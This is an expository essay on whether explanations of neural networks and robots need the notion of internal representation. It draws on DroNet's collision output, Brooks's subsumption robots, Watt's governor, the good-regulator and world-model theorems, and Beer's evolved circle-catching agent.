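# Whether internal representations are needed to explain what neural networks do

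## What it means for one part of a network to send a representation to another

An artificial neural network is a chain of simple numerical operations. Each stage takes in numbers from earlier stages, combines them using weights set during training, and passes new numbers on. Machine learning researchers call these intermediate numbers representations, and often explain what a network does by naming what the numbers represent, such as an edge in a photograph, a place in a maze, or the US state in which a city lies. Neuroscientists speak of brains in much the same way. Critics answer that the numbers have causes and effects, like the states of any other machine, and that once someone has traced these, the word "representation" is only a label. The two sides disagree about whether an explanation of behaviour misses anything if it never mentions what the internal states stand for.

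A small drone makes a good first case, because all its parts are in the open. Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues (2018), in *DroNet*, trained an eight-layer network to fly a drone through city streets without hitting things. The network takes in one greyscale camera frame of 200 by 200 pixels and puts out two numbers. One of them steers. The other, p, lies between 0 and 1, and a short formula outside the network turns it into forward speed:

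new speed = (1 − α) × old speed + α × (1 − p) × top speed

The constant α, which the team set to 0.7, smooths the flight. Suppose the drone is flying at its top speed of 1 metre per second. If p jumps to 0.9, the next speed command is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.37 metres per second. If p stays at 0.9, the command after that is 0.18, and later commands approach 0.1.

The network is module A and the formula is module B. The causal description runs from light to pixels, through the weights to p, and through the formula to the motors. It is complete in that anyone with the weights and the formula can work out the speed command for any sequence of frames. In the representational description, p stands for how near an obstacle is, and the drone slows down because something is near.

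The representational description seems to add two things. First, it groups cases by a shared feature that is relevant to p. A parked van, a hedge and a pedestrian share hardly any pixel values, but in each case something is near. Second, it provides a standard of error. If p rises to 0.9 in front of an empty road, the causal description includes only a large number and a slow drone, whereas under the representational description the number is wrong. The dispute is over whether either addition is more than a convenience.

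It is also hard to say what p stands for. Loquercio and colleagues call it the probability of a collision, but add that strictly speaking it is an index of the network's uncertainty. They conjecture that the network relies on the distance to the objects in view, since it receives a single image and no information about the drone's speed. The team recorded about 32,000 training images from a camera on a bicycle's handlebars and labeled them by hand, using 0 for frames far from an obstacle and 1 for frames very close to one. So p might stand for collision, uncertainty, distance, or likeness to the frames labeled 1, and the causal description is the same in all four cases.

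The number's effect also depends on the module that receives it. *NanoCockpit* (2026), which presents a software framework for palm-sized drones, includes a test in which a similar network outputs collision numbers for the left, centre and right of the image, and the drone brakes when the collision reading passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at 0.05 when the network handled 5 frames a second and at 0.30 when it handled 30, so a reading of 0.1 would make the drone brake in the first setup but not in the second. Any account of what the signal stands for must therefore include the module that receives it as well as the one that sends it.

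### Vehicle, content and the word "feature"

A *module* here is any part of a system that a researcher treats as a single component with inputs and outputs, such as a layer, a group of units, or the drone's speed formula. An *activation* is the number or vector of numbers that a part produces for a given input.

Communication between modules is less tidy in large language models than in the drone. These models are transformers, which alternate attention modules with small networks. The attention modules mostly move information between positions in the text, and the small networks transform it at each position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how each module adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, from which later modules take their input. The sum starts with the encoding of the model's input. A signal from one module to another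 is thus one component of a vector to which many modules contribute, and many later modules can receive it.

Engineers are usually content to call any such activation a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes this working sense as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. It cites a well-known definition of deep learning by LeCun and colleagues, in which each module transforms the representation at one level into a slightly more abstract one at the next. Philosophers use a stricter sense, which Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) adopt in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*: a representation is an internal component whose *function* is to carry content about something outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. They presume that engineers chose the word because they took activations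 to play this stricter role.

A representation in the stricter sense has a *vehicle*, the physical or computational state that does the representing, and a *content*, which is what that state represents. On a paper map, the vehicle is the printed lines and the content is the land. In the drone, the vehicle is the value of one output unit on a given frame, and the content, if the team's conjecture is right, is the nearness of an obstacle. An experimenter can find, measure and overwrite the vehicle, but can't find the content by searching the network's weights.

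Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, tends to use the word "feature" both for parts of a network and for the properties of the input they represent. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* traces this double use in two founding papers of the field. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "features are connected by weights", which puts features inside the network, but also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which puts them in the picture. Elhage and colleagues in 2022 mostly meant properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but they also counted curve detectors, which are parts of a network, as features.

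More recent definitions still differ on whether a feature is a vehicle or a content. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction, whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. This makes the feature a vehicle. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a feature is a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, which makes it a content. The paper uses two other terms to describe the vehicle. The *feature vector* φ is the direction that encodes the pattern, and the *feature activation* f is a number for how strongly the pattern is present. A layer's whole activation is then the weighted sum f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + ….

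Even researchers who use "representation" to mean something internal disagree about what it is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space, the elements of a dictionary that a second network learns from the activations, and the nodes of a circuit. It treats this ambiguity as a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, finds a similar ambiguity among neuroscientists, who loosely take the vehicle (the thing that carries the representation) to be neurons, spikes, or electrical or chemical processes.

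Confusing a representation's content with its vehicle matters because the two call for different experiments. Whether an image classifier represents dogs or only fluffy things is a question about content, and a researcher would vary the pictures to test it. To answer questions about vehicles, such as which layer encodes them and whether it uses a single unit or a direction across many units, the researcher has to examine the network's internals.

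### Information, usefulness, format and use

Researchers use the word "representation" no more consistently than "feature". Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed researchers across the cognitive sciences and concluded that the field's use of the word is confused and unclear. They discussed this finding with three of their critics on a podcast from The Transmitter (2025). *Use and usability*, by a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), offers a more constructive response. It distinguishes four things people may mean when they call an internal state a representation, rather than defining the term.

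- The state **carries information** if it depends statistically on something in the world.
- The information is **useful** if it bears on the system's goals. A rat looking for food in a maze can generally ignore the texture of the walls, until the task changes to climbing out.
- The information is in a **usable format** if later stages could extract it. The retina's output contains enough to identify an object, but only after much further processing.
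- The state is **actually used** if it makes a causal difference downstream.

The drone example shows that these can occur separately. The 40,000 pixels of the camera frame carry useful information about obstacles, but the speed formula cannot take them as input. The number p puts some of that information into a format the formula accepts. If α is 0, the term containing p drops out, and the drone keeps whatever speed it had. Nothing would then use p, even though it would carry the same information as before, just as relevant to the drone's task and just as easy to read.

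For Baker and colleagues, the user of a state is whatever process takes the state as input and performs the task in question, so "use" does not require a little person inside the machine. The user may be a whole animal or a single brain area, and in the drone it is one line of arithmetic.

They build three levels of thinking about representation from the four aspects. They do not rank the levels, since each serves a different kind of research.

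At **Level 1**, a representation only has to carry information. Any state that depends on something in the world represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited or anxious the person is. Much of machine learning uses this standard because it lets researchers compare encodings without first arguing over whether they are representations. But the standard doesn't account for error. People who put on glasses that flip the incoming image at first reach to the wrong side of an object, even though their visual systems carry as much information about its position as before. Level 1 also assigns too many contents to a single state. A simple cell in the primary visual cortex responds to a bright patch beside a dark one, and at this level it represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and an element of a texture, all at once. The standard has an odd consequence for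 modules, too. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no stage of processing can add information about the world that its input lacked. Judged by information alone, DroNet only discards most of the information in a photograph.

**Level 2** requires information to be useful, in a usable format, or both. A module can therefore contribute by making information that was hard to extract from the pixels easy to read. The standard test is to train a linear decoder, which computes a weighted sum of activations, to recover some property. Neuroscientists say that the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual pathway, represents what kind of object an animal is seeing partly because such a decoder can recover it from the activity there. Level 2 also allows for misrepresentation. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose that the brain's face area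 responds to an outlet just as it does to a face. At Level 1, the area correctly represents "face or outlet". If we also assume that its task is to find other people, the response to the outlet is a misrepresentation. But the researcher chooses both that assumption and the decoder, and Level 2 provides no way to settle a disagreement about either. It also doesn't consider whether anything downstream uses the information.

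Under **Level 3**, a state counts as a representation only if the system actually uses the information it carries. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many parts of its nervous system carry information about direction. Intervening on one of them, the motion area MT, changes the monkey's decisions, so MT's activity counts as a representation of motion. Activity elsewhere that carries the same information does not count if disturbing it has no discernible effect. Level 3 excludes states that matter only for later learning, such as the memory of how a foreign phrase sounds before one knows what it means. More seriously, it does not determine what a state represents. In frogs, a brain region called the optic tectum responds to small, dark, moving shapes and triggers the snap at prey. Biologists established this decades ago, but researchers still dispute whether the activity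 represents frog food or small moving objects. Similarly, nobody doubts that the drone's formula uses p, but this does not rule out any of the four readings of p.

At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they think about representations and the level at which they publish. Some marked a higher level for their thinking than for their publishing, and nobody did the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it fits the group's report that the literature often treats a correlation between neurons and a stimulus as evidence that later regions use that correlation.

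### Three questions that often run together

Much of the quarrel over representation comes from treating three questions as one.

One question is whether there is a mediating state, meaning an identifiable state that passes the effect of the input on to the output. The drone plainly has one, since the image can affect the speed only through p. In a brain or a large network, the answer may be very unclear, because many groups of units can share one function and a single group can serve many functions.

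A causal link between a state and whatever triggers it does not settle whether the state has content, for a reason that Landau and Keren take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a certain brain state occurs when a person sees a dog and also when the person sees a horse in poor light. If content is whatever causes the state, then the state means "dog or horse-in-poor-light", and the person who sees the horse has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The usual solution ties content to function, meaning what evolution, learning or design set the state up to do, and what later parts of the system do with it. Williams and colleagues cite work by Harding that turns such criteria into tests for language models.

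Citing a signal's content can improve an explanation even if we leave open whether the signal has that content. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, imagines finding an unknown computer on a beach. The finder would probably treat its electrical pulses as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logic gates, because logic then serves as a useful model of how the parts affect one another, whether or not the pulses "really" represent anything. Chemero (2000), in *Anti-representationalism and the dynamical stance*, splits the case against representations into an ontological thesis, about what cognitive systems contain, and an epistemological one, about how best to explain them. He gives reasons to think the ontological thesis is false but argues that the epistemological one might still be true, in which case a system could contain representations that its best explanation doesn't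 need to mention.

Some roboticists and dynamical theorists hold that a system can control its behaviour well without any inner state that stands in for the world. Others accept that networks have rich internal states, but look for the explanation in how activity unfolds over time or in the weights that training produced. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, summarise Krakauer and Ramsey's argument that a "causal mediator" explains and predicts as much as a representation does. Realists about representation reply that some states do have content, and that whether this content matches the world explains why behaviour succeeds or fails. Deflationists hold that the representational description is a tool the observer chooses, justified by what it helps people to model, predict or build.

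## Robots and engine governors explained without representations

Early mobile robots, such as Shakey and the Cart, worked from an internal description of their surroundings. A perception module turned sensor readings into a model of the world, a planner found a path through the model, and a third module drove the motors. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought this division into functions had created the need for representations. A planner with no sensors of its own gets all its information about the world from the perception module, so the two need a shared code for walls, doors and routes.

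In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991, finished by 1987), Brooks proposed dividing a robot by activity instead. Each part runs all the way from sensing to action and produces one kind of behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles. The parts run in parallel and interact mainly with the world rather than with one another. Brooks wrote that representation had become the central topic of AI only because it gave isolated modules and conference papers an interface. He thought it was the wrong thing to use in building most of an intelligent system.

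### Three layers of control

Brooks's first robot, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonar sensors and three layers of control. Each layer was a small network of finite state machines, simple programs that switched between a few states and sent one another short messages along fixed wires.

The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things. Once a second, a machine named *sonar* converts the echoes into distances and directions and sends the result to two other machines. *Collide* sends a halt message to the machine that drives the robot forward if anything lies straight ahead. *Feelforce* treats each echo as an object that pushes the robot away. The push falls with the square of the distance, so an object one metre away pushes four times as hard as one two metres away. If the combined push passes a threshold, the robot turns in the direction of that push and drives off. With only this layer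 running, the robot sits still in an empty room and moves away when a person walks up to it.

The second layer makes the robot wander. About every ten seconds it generates a random heading, which a machine named *avoid* treats as a pull and adds to the pushes from the sonars. The third layer makes the robot explore. When the robot is standing still, this layer looks for a distant free space, picks a path there and sends the heading to *avoid*. Obstacles may still push the robot off course, so a machine named *integrate* tracks the path the robot actually takes, and another, *pathplan*, uses this to correct the heading.

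Higher layers act on lower ones by suppression and inhibition. In suppression, a message from the higher layer replaces any messages on a lower layer's wire for a set time. *Avoid* suppresses the lowest layer's turning commands, so the robot moves roughly where the higher layer directs it but still bends around obstacles. Inhibition blocks the messages on a wire without replacing them. The explore layer inhibits wandering while it looks for free space, because any movement would make the view out of date. The engineers could therefore get the lowest layer working alone, then add the others without rewriting it.

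### What a passed number means

In this design, one machine passes a number to another, and Brooks argued that nobody can interpret the number without looking at the state of both machines. The palm-sized drone in *NanoCockpit* partly supports his argument, since the same collision reading makes it brake under one threshold and fly on under another.

Brooks also anticipated the reply that his robots have implicit representations. An observer could always define something that the numbers and wires encode, given a suitable mapping from the whole system to some other domain. Brooks refused to call this a representation because it differs too much from the representations of traditional AI. His robots have no variables for a reasoning process to fill in and no rules to select by matching patterns.

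Those reasons show that the robot doesn't manipulate symbols, but symbols are only one format for representations. The robot could still have representations in the broader sense, where a state stands for something because a later process uses the information it carries. Allen contains a fairly clear example. Brooks called the message from *sonar* a map, and the name fits because each reading gives the distance to the nearest surface in some direction. An engineer could work this out from the sensors and the *sonar* machine alone, before learning what *collide* and *feelforce* do with the message. Those two machines use it for quite different purposes, and it can serve both because it gives distances.

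The receiver still matters, though. *Feelforce* makes the robot retreat from a stray echo just as it would from a wall. This is a mistake if the number stands for an obstacle, but not if it stands only for an echo, and we can't tell which from *sonar* alone.

*Integrate* is a harder case for Brooks than the sonar map, which describes what is around the robot now. *Integrate* holds an estimate of how far the robot has travelled since it chose its target, which no sensor reading shows directly. If the wheels slip, the estimate is wrong, *pathplan* corrects towards the wrong place, and the robot misses its target even though every machine has followed its rules. It is natural to explain the miss by saying that the robot's estimate of its position was wrong, but, as with the drone, a purely causal account would predict the same miss.

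Another of the group's robots, Herbert, came much closer to doing without stored states. Herbert wandered around looking for soda cans, picked one up and carried it back to where it had started. Its designers let it keep no state for longer than three seconds and allowed no messages between its behaviour modules. One module used a laser to find a can and drove the robot until its arm lined up with the can, but it sent no signal to the arm. Instead, the arm's modules read the wheel sensors and started moving the arm once the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can. To get home, Herbert followed rules such as turning left after going south through a door. It used different sets of rules depending on whether the hand held a can, which it detected from the gap between the fingers. Herbert picked up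 cans more than a hundred times and did the whole job, from search to return, in one final demonstration.

Herbert seemed to onlookers to plan paths and build maps, but it did neither. This is good evidence that purposeful behaviour alone doesn't show that a robot has a map. The gap between Herbert's fingers, however, would qualify as a representation on the strictest of the three levels that Baker and colleagues distinguish, because it carries the information that Herbert has a can and the navigation rules use that information. The vehicle of this representation is in the hand instead of in a computer's memory.

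Brooks later dismissed as invalid the criticism that he had ruled out every representation of the world. He rejected the representation schemes of traditional AI and explicit representations of goals, but he allowed partial models that contain only what a particular layer needs. His example was Toto, a robot by his colleague Maja Matarić that built a map of offices from landmarks such as walls and corridors. Each landmark gets its own small group of finite state machines, with links to the groups for neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer excites the group for that place. The excitation spreads along the links, adding up the distance, until it reaches the group for the robot's present position and gives the direction of the shortest route, so the robot needs no separate planner to read the map.

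This narrows the disagreement a good deal. Brooks opposed a central store of symbols that other programs consult. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) requires only that a model capture the properties relevant to its purpose, and Toto's network of landmarks meets that standard. An opponent of representations who wants a stronger conclusion than Brooks's needs a case in which nothing stands in for anything else.

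### Watt's governor and a computational rival

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder offered such a case. He compared the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine's flywheel turning at constant speed, while the load and steam pressure varied, with a computational governor of his own invention. The computational governor would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the required change in pressure, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. At each step, one part would pass the next a number representing a speed, a pressure or a valve position.

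Watt's device regulates the engine's speed without doing any of this. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. As the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows down, the arms drop, and the valve opens again.

Van Gelder described the device with two equations. Let θ be the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω the speed of the engine. In simple form:

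acceleration of θ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r × (velocity of θ)

rate of change of ω = F(ω, valve setting, load), where the valve setting depends on θ

In these equations, n is the ratio of the spindle's speed to the engine's, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms, and r measures friction at the hinge. In the equation for the arms, the first term is the outward swing, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is friction. F stands for the engine's mechanics, which van Gelder left unspecified. The equations are coupled, meaning each contains a quantity whose change the other describes.

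Suppose someone disconnects the valve, so that the engine speed stays fixed. The arms come to rest where swing and gravity balance. For raised arms, this happens when cos θ = g / (l(nω)²). If the arms are 0.4 metres long, the angle is about 47 degrees when the spindle turns at 6 radians per second and 60 degrees when it turns at 7. Van Gelder argued that it is misleading to conclude from this that the angle represents the speed.

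Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the arm angle does represent the speed. Both philosophers take a representation to be a state that stands in for something else and so allows a system to behave appropriately. Bechtel adds that a representation must have a user, here the valve mechanism, and that what it represents depends more on the user's needs than on any correlation. Even if a radiation leak detector produced only false alarms, each alarm would still represent a leak.

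Van Gelder argued mainly that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, so the notion isn't needed to explain it. Bechtel answers that these explanations may use the idea without the word. The governor's parts work on different physical principles: steam pressure drives the flywheel, rotation raises the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn speed into a form that the linkage can use. An explanation for someone who didn't understand the device would have to start with this.

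Van Gelder also denied that angle and speed correlate properly. When the engine speeds up from 6 to 7 radians per second at the spindle, the arms take time to swing up from 47 degrees to 60, and while they are still rising they are already closing the valve and so changing the speed. Unless the system has settled, the angle corresponds to a speed the engine no longer has. Bechtel accepts the delay and counts it as partial misrepresentation, which any account of representation has to allow for anyway.

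That reply works, but it doesn't explain why some governors regulate their engines well and others don't. The governor does its useful work when the speed is changing, which is when the angle is wrong. How well it works depends heavily on friction. With too little friction, the arms keep overshooting, and the engine speeds up and slows down without settling. The formula for the resting angle doesn't contain the friction term, r. Two governors could therefore have the same relation between angle and speed at rest, and by Bechtel's account the same content, though one regulates its engine and the other fails. An engineer needs the equations to tell them apart.

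The argument van Gelder considered deepest was that arm angle and engine speed determine each other at every moment, a relationship he thought too subtle to be described as one thing standing for another. Bechtel's position is stronger here, because a stand-in can affect the thing it stands for. A thermostat's reading of a room's temperature is still a reading even though it soon changes that temperature.

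Chemero distinguishes between what a system contains and what its best explanation mentions. With this distinction, one can grant Bechtel that the arm angle meets a reasonable definition of representation and still ask what this adds once the equations are available, since they already give the angle and the speed at every moment. Bechtel's account explains why the arms are there, which the equations alone do not. But an engineer can also state that purpose without mentioning representation, by saying that the arms convert rotation into a movement that can shift a valve.

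Bechtel also applies this thinking to fermentation, which stops when a shortage of the molecule ADP carries the information that the cell has all the energy it can use. If that is a representation, then representations are common in chemistry, and finding one in a brain or a network is a modest discovery. However, Bechtel calls these very low-level representations, and suggests that dynamical theorists may really object to higher-level ones, such as concepts and linguistic symbols.

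The governor was only a model for cognition. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) defended the broader claim that "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" as an open empirical hypothesis. He and Robert Port had already granted that states and long-run patterns of a dynamical system might represent things. So the governor shows that good control doesn't require a sequence of calculations on symbols, but it doesn't show what goes on inside a system that learns. Researchers have since applied the same mathematics to evolved and trained networks.

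### Does good control require a model?

Well before Brooks built his robots, Conant and Ashby (1970) published a theorem meant to prove that regulation requires modelling, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. If they were right, both Allen and the governor would have to contain models to the extent that they regulate well.

The proof uses three sets: the system's states S, the regulator's actions R, and the outcomes Z. A fixed rule gives the outcome for each pair of state and action. The system's states occur with fixed probabilities, and the regulator can respond to each state with one action or choose randomly among several. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, or how spread out they are. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same.

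In a greenhouse, heating on a cold day and cooling on a hot day both give 20 degrees, while cooling on a cold day gives 0 and heating on a hot day gives 40. A controller that heats on cold days and cools on hot ones always produces 20 degrees, so the entropy of the temperature is zero. If an optimal controller sometimes responded to the same weather with actions that led to different temperatures, shifting some probability from one action to the other could make the distribution of temperatures more uneven and so lower the entropy. This is impossible, because an optimal controller's entropy is already as low as it can be. All the actions that an optimal controller uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and one can discard all but one of them without loss, which leaves a rule that assigns a single action to each state.

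Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's actions are a function of the system's states. They call such a regulator a model of the system. They acknowledge that more complicated regulators can do equally well without being models, and that "model" can be defined in so many ways that one could make almost any such claim true by picking the right definition.

They inferred that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment. The theorem doesn't support that inference. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the function may be constant. If the greenhouse were so well insulated that leaving the heater on kept it at 20 degrees in any weather, "always heat" would be an optimal regulator and would count as a model of the weather, despite containing no information about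 it. The measure of success is also odd, since a greenhouse permanently at freezing point would have zero entropy too.

The theorem changes little for Watt's governor. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance from those that respond only after something has gone wrong. A cow is an example of the first kind, because it starts to warm itself when its skin meets cold air, before its blood cools. The governor is of the second, inferior kind, because its arms move only after the engine's speed has changed. Even for an ideal governor, the theorem would establish only that each speed has its own response, which van Gelder never denied.

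Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, prove a much stronger result, and they name Brooks as the main proponent of the opposite view. Their agents have many goals instead of one. The environment has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully, every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them stay the same over time. The agent is a *policy*, a rule that maps the history so far and a goal to an action. Goals can be sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another, and can include alternatives. The agent can be imperfect, but its chance of achieving any goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

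The proof is based on a method of questioning the agent. Suppose a robot faces a door that opens 35 per cent of the time when pushed. An experimenter gives it a goal with two alternatives, both of which require pushing the door twenty times. One is achieved if the door opens at most k times, and the other if it opens more than k times. The robot's first action commits it to one of them. For k = 6, a perfect agent picks "more than 6", which has a probability of about 0.58. For k = 7, it picks "at most 7", which has a probability of about 0.60. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the door typically opens about 7 times in 20, or 35 per cent of the time. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the probabilities for the whole environment.

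Richens and colleagues call the result a world model. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and at most 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore encode the environment more accurately. The researchers also trained agents in a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell at about the predicted rate as goals got longer.

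A second theorem covers agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their first action. An optimal policy for such goals contains no information about the transition probabilities, so these agents don't need a world model. This fits Brooks's robots rather well, since Allen's lowest layer responds to the echoes it has just received. The governor takes no goals as input. Neither Allen nor the governor is a general agent, so the first theorem doesn't apply to either. That theorem does count against Brooks's larger ambition of extending his approach to all of intelligence, if that meant building systems from which no model of their world could be recovered.

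Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the environment. For agents that don't act at random, goals with just two alternatives are enough.

### A model that someone can recover

None of this shows that an agent *uses* a world model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the policy encodes a model, and that they make no claim about whether the agent plans with it. Their proof considers only how the agent's outputs relate to its inputs, so an enormous table that listed the right action for every history and goal would satisfy its assumptions. An experimenter could recover the probabilities from this table, yet no entry stands for a probability, and looking up an action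 involves no calculation with one. In the terms of Baker and colleagues, the table carries the information, and the experimenter converts it into a usable format.

Cifuentes discusses a strange consequence of the theorem that makes the gap clearer. Suppose every state of the environment looks the same to the agent. The theorem still applies, so an optimal agent's policy encodes the transition probabilities of a world it can't observe. For the goals in the proof, these probabilities affect only the agent's first action, which commits it to the likelier alternative. After that, it moves mostly at random. The policy encodes the probabilities because the experimenter's goals refer to the true states. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without encoding anything about the hidden world.

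The inference also fails in the other direction, because an agent might have an accurate internal model but plan badly with it. Richens and colleagues note that their method could then miss the model, while a probe of the agent's activations might find it. Researchers have to examine a system's internals to find out whether one module holds a model and passes it to another. They can do this with Toto. Its landmark network lies between the request to go somewhere and the direction of travel, so changing a link in the network should change the route.

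### Absent and abstract things

Brooks's robots and the governor respond to things that are nearly always present, which may limit what anyone can conclude from them. The flywheel turns the spindle continuously, and the can is within range of Herbert's sensors when the arm moves. In 1994, a year before van Gelder's article, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that critics of representation had generalised from easy cases of this sort, and described other tasks as "representation-hungry".

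One kind of representation-hungry task involves things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, such as planning next month's journey or working out what would have happened if a bridge had been closed. These things can't guide behaviour directly, so something inside the system apparently has to stand in for them. The other kind involves properties that are present but don't correspond to any simple physical feature. Valuable objects, for instance, have no common shape, colour or weight. A system that picks them out must treat some very different inputs alike and some similar inputs differently, so it seems to need an internal state that groups the valuable objects together.

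Whether a task is representation-hungry can depend on the sensors. Allen detects nearness easily because the delay of an echo gives the distance almost directly. For DroNet's single camera, detecting nearness is closer to the second kind of representation-hungry task, and the network's collision number does the grouping that Clark and Toribio would predict. *Integrate* and Toto's map fit the first kind because they deal with distance already covered and places out of sight. In Brooks's own laboratory, states that look like representations turned up in the tasks where Clark and Toribio would expect them. Bechtel mentions their argument with some sympathy, but warns that many tasks may seem to need higher-level representations and turn out not to.

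Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin tried to answer the challenge in 2014. They argue that appealing to absent and abstract things cannot advance the debate, because whether thinking about them requires representations depends on whether simpler forms of cognition do. Past events must have changed a system in a suitable way for it to handle a task that involves something absent, but it doesn't follow that the change *stands for* the absent thing. A path worn into a lawn by earlier walkers affects where people walk today, but few would say that it represents those walkers.

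Their argument is right that the hungry tasks don't establish content, though the tasks are good evidence for lasting internal states that shape later behaviour. The results of Richens and colleagues don't establish content either, but they add that the policy of an agent with long enough goals must encode a great deal about the environment. Toto's network, however, differs importantly from the worn path. It has parts that correspond to particular places and links that correspond to the routes between them, and Toto can use it to reach any landmark it has stored. If one link were wrong, Toto would set off in the wrong direction for some destinations and the right direction for others, and anyone who read the network as a map could predict which.

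## Networks explained through their dynamics or their weights

Brooks and Watt designed their machines, so they knew what each part was for before anyone asked whether it represented anything. Nobody designs the inside of a network that learns or evolves, but some researchers still explain such networks without first asking what the internal states represent. Some describe how activity changes over time, as van Gelder did for the governor, and others analyze the network's weights.

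### An agent that catches circles

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Randall Beer analysed a simulated agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. The agent is a disc that slides left and right while one object at a time drops towards it. Seven rays fan out from it over an angle of 30 degrees. When an object crosses a ray, that ray's sensory neuron receives an input that is stronger the nearer the object is. The seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which also act on one another and drive two motor neurons, making 14 neurons in total.

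Each neuron has a state s that changes according to a simple rule:

τ × (rate of change of s) = −s + weighted input from other neurons + input from the ray, if any

The time constant τ determines how slowly the neuron responds. A neuron with a large τ is still responding to what the rays hit a moment ago.

An evolutionary algorithm chose the weights, thresholds and time constants. It scored agents only on their final position, which had to be close to circles and far from diamonds. The best agent scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 drops used in evolution and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 random ones. It first centres the object in its view, then moves back and forth beneath it. These movements shrink until the agent stops if the object is a circle, and end in a large move away if it is a diamond.

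Beer also tested the agent on shapes it had not encountered before and found that width mattered most. The agent caught objects up to about 33 units wide and avoided most wider ones, which makes sense because the circles were 30 units wide and the diamonds 42.4. But it also caught shapes about 40 units wide, while avoiding slightly narrower or wider ones.

A network that measured the width, compared it with a threshold and then decided would explain the boundary at 33 units but not the catches at 40. This account also fits badly with another of Beer's experiments. He swapped the circle for a diamond, or the reverse, partway through the fall. The agent could be committed to catching at one moment and uncommitted shortly afterwards, and this continued until the fall was nearly over.

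### Attractors and a lag

Beer's own explanation starts with the object frozen at one place in the agent's view. The network's activity then settles into an attractor, a state that nearby states move towards, and this state fixes a constant sideways speed. Repeating this for every place gives a map with regions where the agent would move to centre the object, regions where it would move away, and a region straight ahead where it would stop. The central avoidance regions are larger and begin further from the agent for diamonds than for circles, because a wider object crosses more rays at a given distance.

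During a real fall, the activity always lags behind the map because the object and the agent keep moving. Beer calls this lag "neuronal inertia". It carries the agent past the object, and the centring regions then turn it back, which produces the scanning. By the time a circle reaches the stopping region on the last scan, the agent has too little inertia to leave that region. A diamond meets an avoidance region after the first scan, and the agent moves away. When Beer reduced the lag by making the interneurons respond faster, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart.

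The paths from many starting positions form two bundles, one for objects that start on the left and one for those that start on the right. For circles, the bundles cross three times and merge where they would have crossed a fourth time, which is a catch. With wider objects, everything happens earlier in the fall, so the bundles miss this meeting point and separate. But at a width of about 40 units, they merge at the third crossing, which explains the strange catches.

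If this is right, still wider objects should produce two more bands of mistaken catches, as the bundles merge at the second crossing and then at the first. Beer tried diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both bands, one between about 48 and 54 units and the other starting at about 59. On the last scan under a circle, one interneuron shuts off another that has been driving the movement. Beer also predicted that cutting the connection between them at just that moment would make the agent slide past the circle, and it did.

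These results count against the view that only a representational description can predict behaviour in new cases. Beer predicted mistakes that nobody had seen, on objects the agent had never encountered, without saying what any neuron's activity stood for.

### Whether anything stands for width

Beer found no circle detectors or corner detectors in the network, and no evidence that any combination of interneuron activity represents width. The same interneurons become active several times as an object falls, whether it is a circle or a diamond. He compares the agent's mistakes to a juggler's mistimed throw, because the agent's movements become mistimed relative to the object's and no inner state needs to be false.

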